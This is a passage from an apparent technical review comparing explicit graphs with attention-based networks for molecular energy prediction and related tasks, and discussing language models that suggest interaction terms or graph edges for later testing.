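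Qu and colleagues consider the quadratic compute of global attention manageable for systems of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 atoms, but a local graph has the further advantage of scaling much better beyond that.

Explicit graphs no longer have an advantage in predicting molecular energies, where AllScAIP's error was 0.64 meV per atom and eSEN's was 0.84. They do worse when distant atoms matter. On stretched or compressed molecules, AllScAIP's energy error was 10 meV, compared with 110 meV for eSEN. Outside chemistry, weather models without an explicit graph forecast well, and dense image features overtook slots on the easier question-answering tests when the network was large enough and had enough data.

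### Combining graphs with general networks

Many recent systems build in some structure and learn the rest. PET runs a transformer over the edges around each atom, and AllScAIP adds global attention to a local graph. Qu and colleagues built in the assumptions they expected to be hard to learn precisely, including locality and the conservation of energy, but let the model learn rotational behavior from data. Before training, the model's predicted forces for rotated molecules had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the correctly rotated forces. After training on 102 million examples, the similarity was 0.9999, the same as for a leading equivariant model.

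Conservation of energy is harder to teach from examples than rotational symmetry. A model can learn rotational symmetry from rotated copies of the data, but Bigi and colleagues know of no similarly simple way to teach energy conservation. AllScAIP guarantees conservation by calculating forces from how the predicted energy changes as atoms move.

A language model can add knowledge that is in neither the architecture nor the recordings. In COSINE, Liang and colleagues use one to suggest terms for the interaction rule. The method tests each suggestion before accepting it, so a bad one does little harm. COSINE learns the edges by adjusting a table of edge scores, not from the language model's suggestions.

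The same arrangement could also propose a graph. Given the labels "pusher", "block" and "target outline", a language model could suggest an edge from the pusher to the block and none from the outline, and a learner could compare this graph with alternatives. This would narrow the search for a graph a lot when the entities have informative names. But prediction error is a poor test of edges, as MTGNN's results on simulated genes showed. To test a proposed edge properly, the learner would also have to intervene, for example by moving the pusher and checking whether the block responds.
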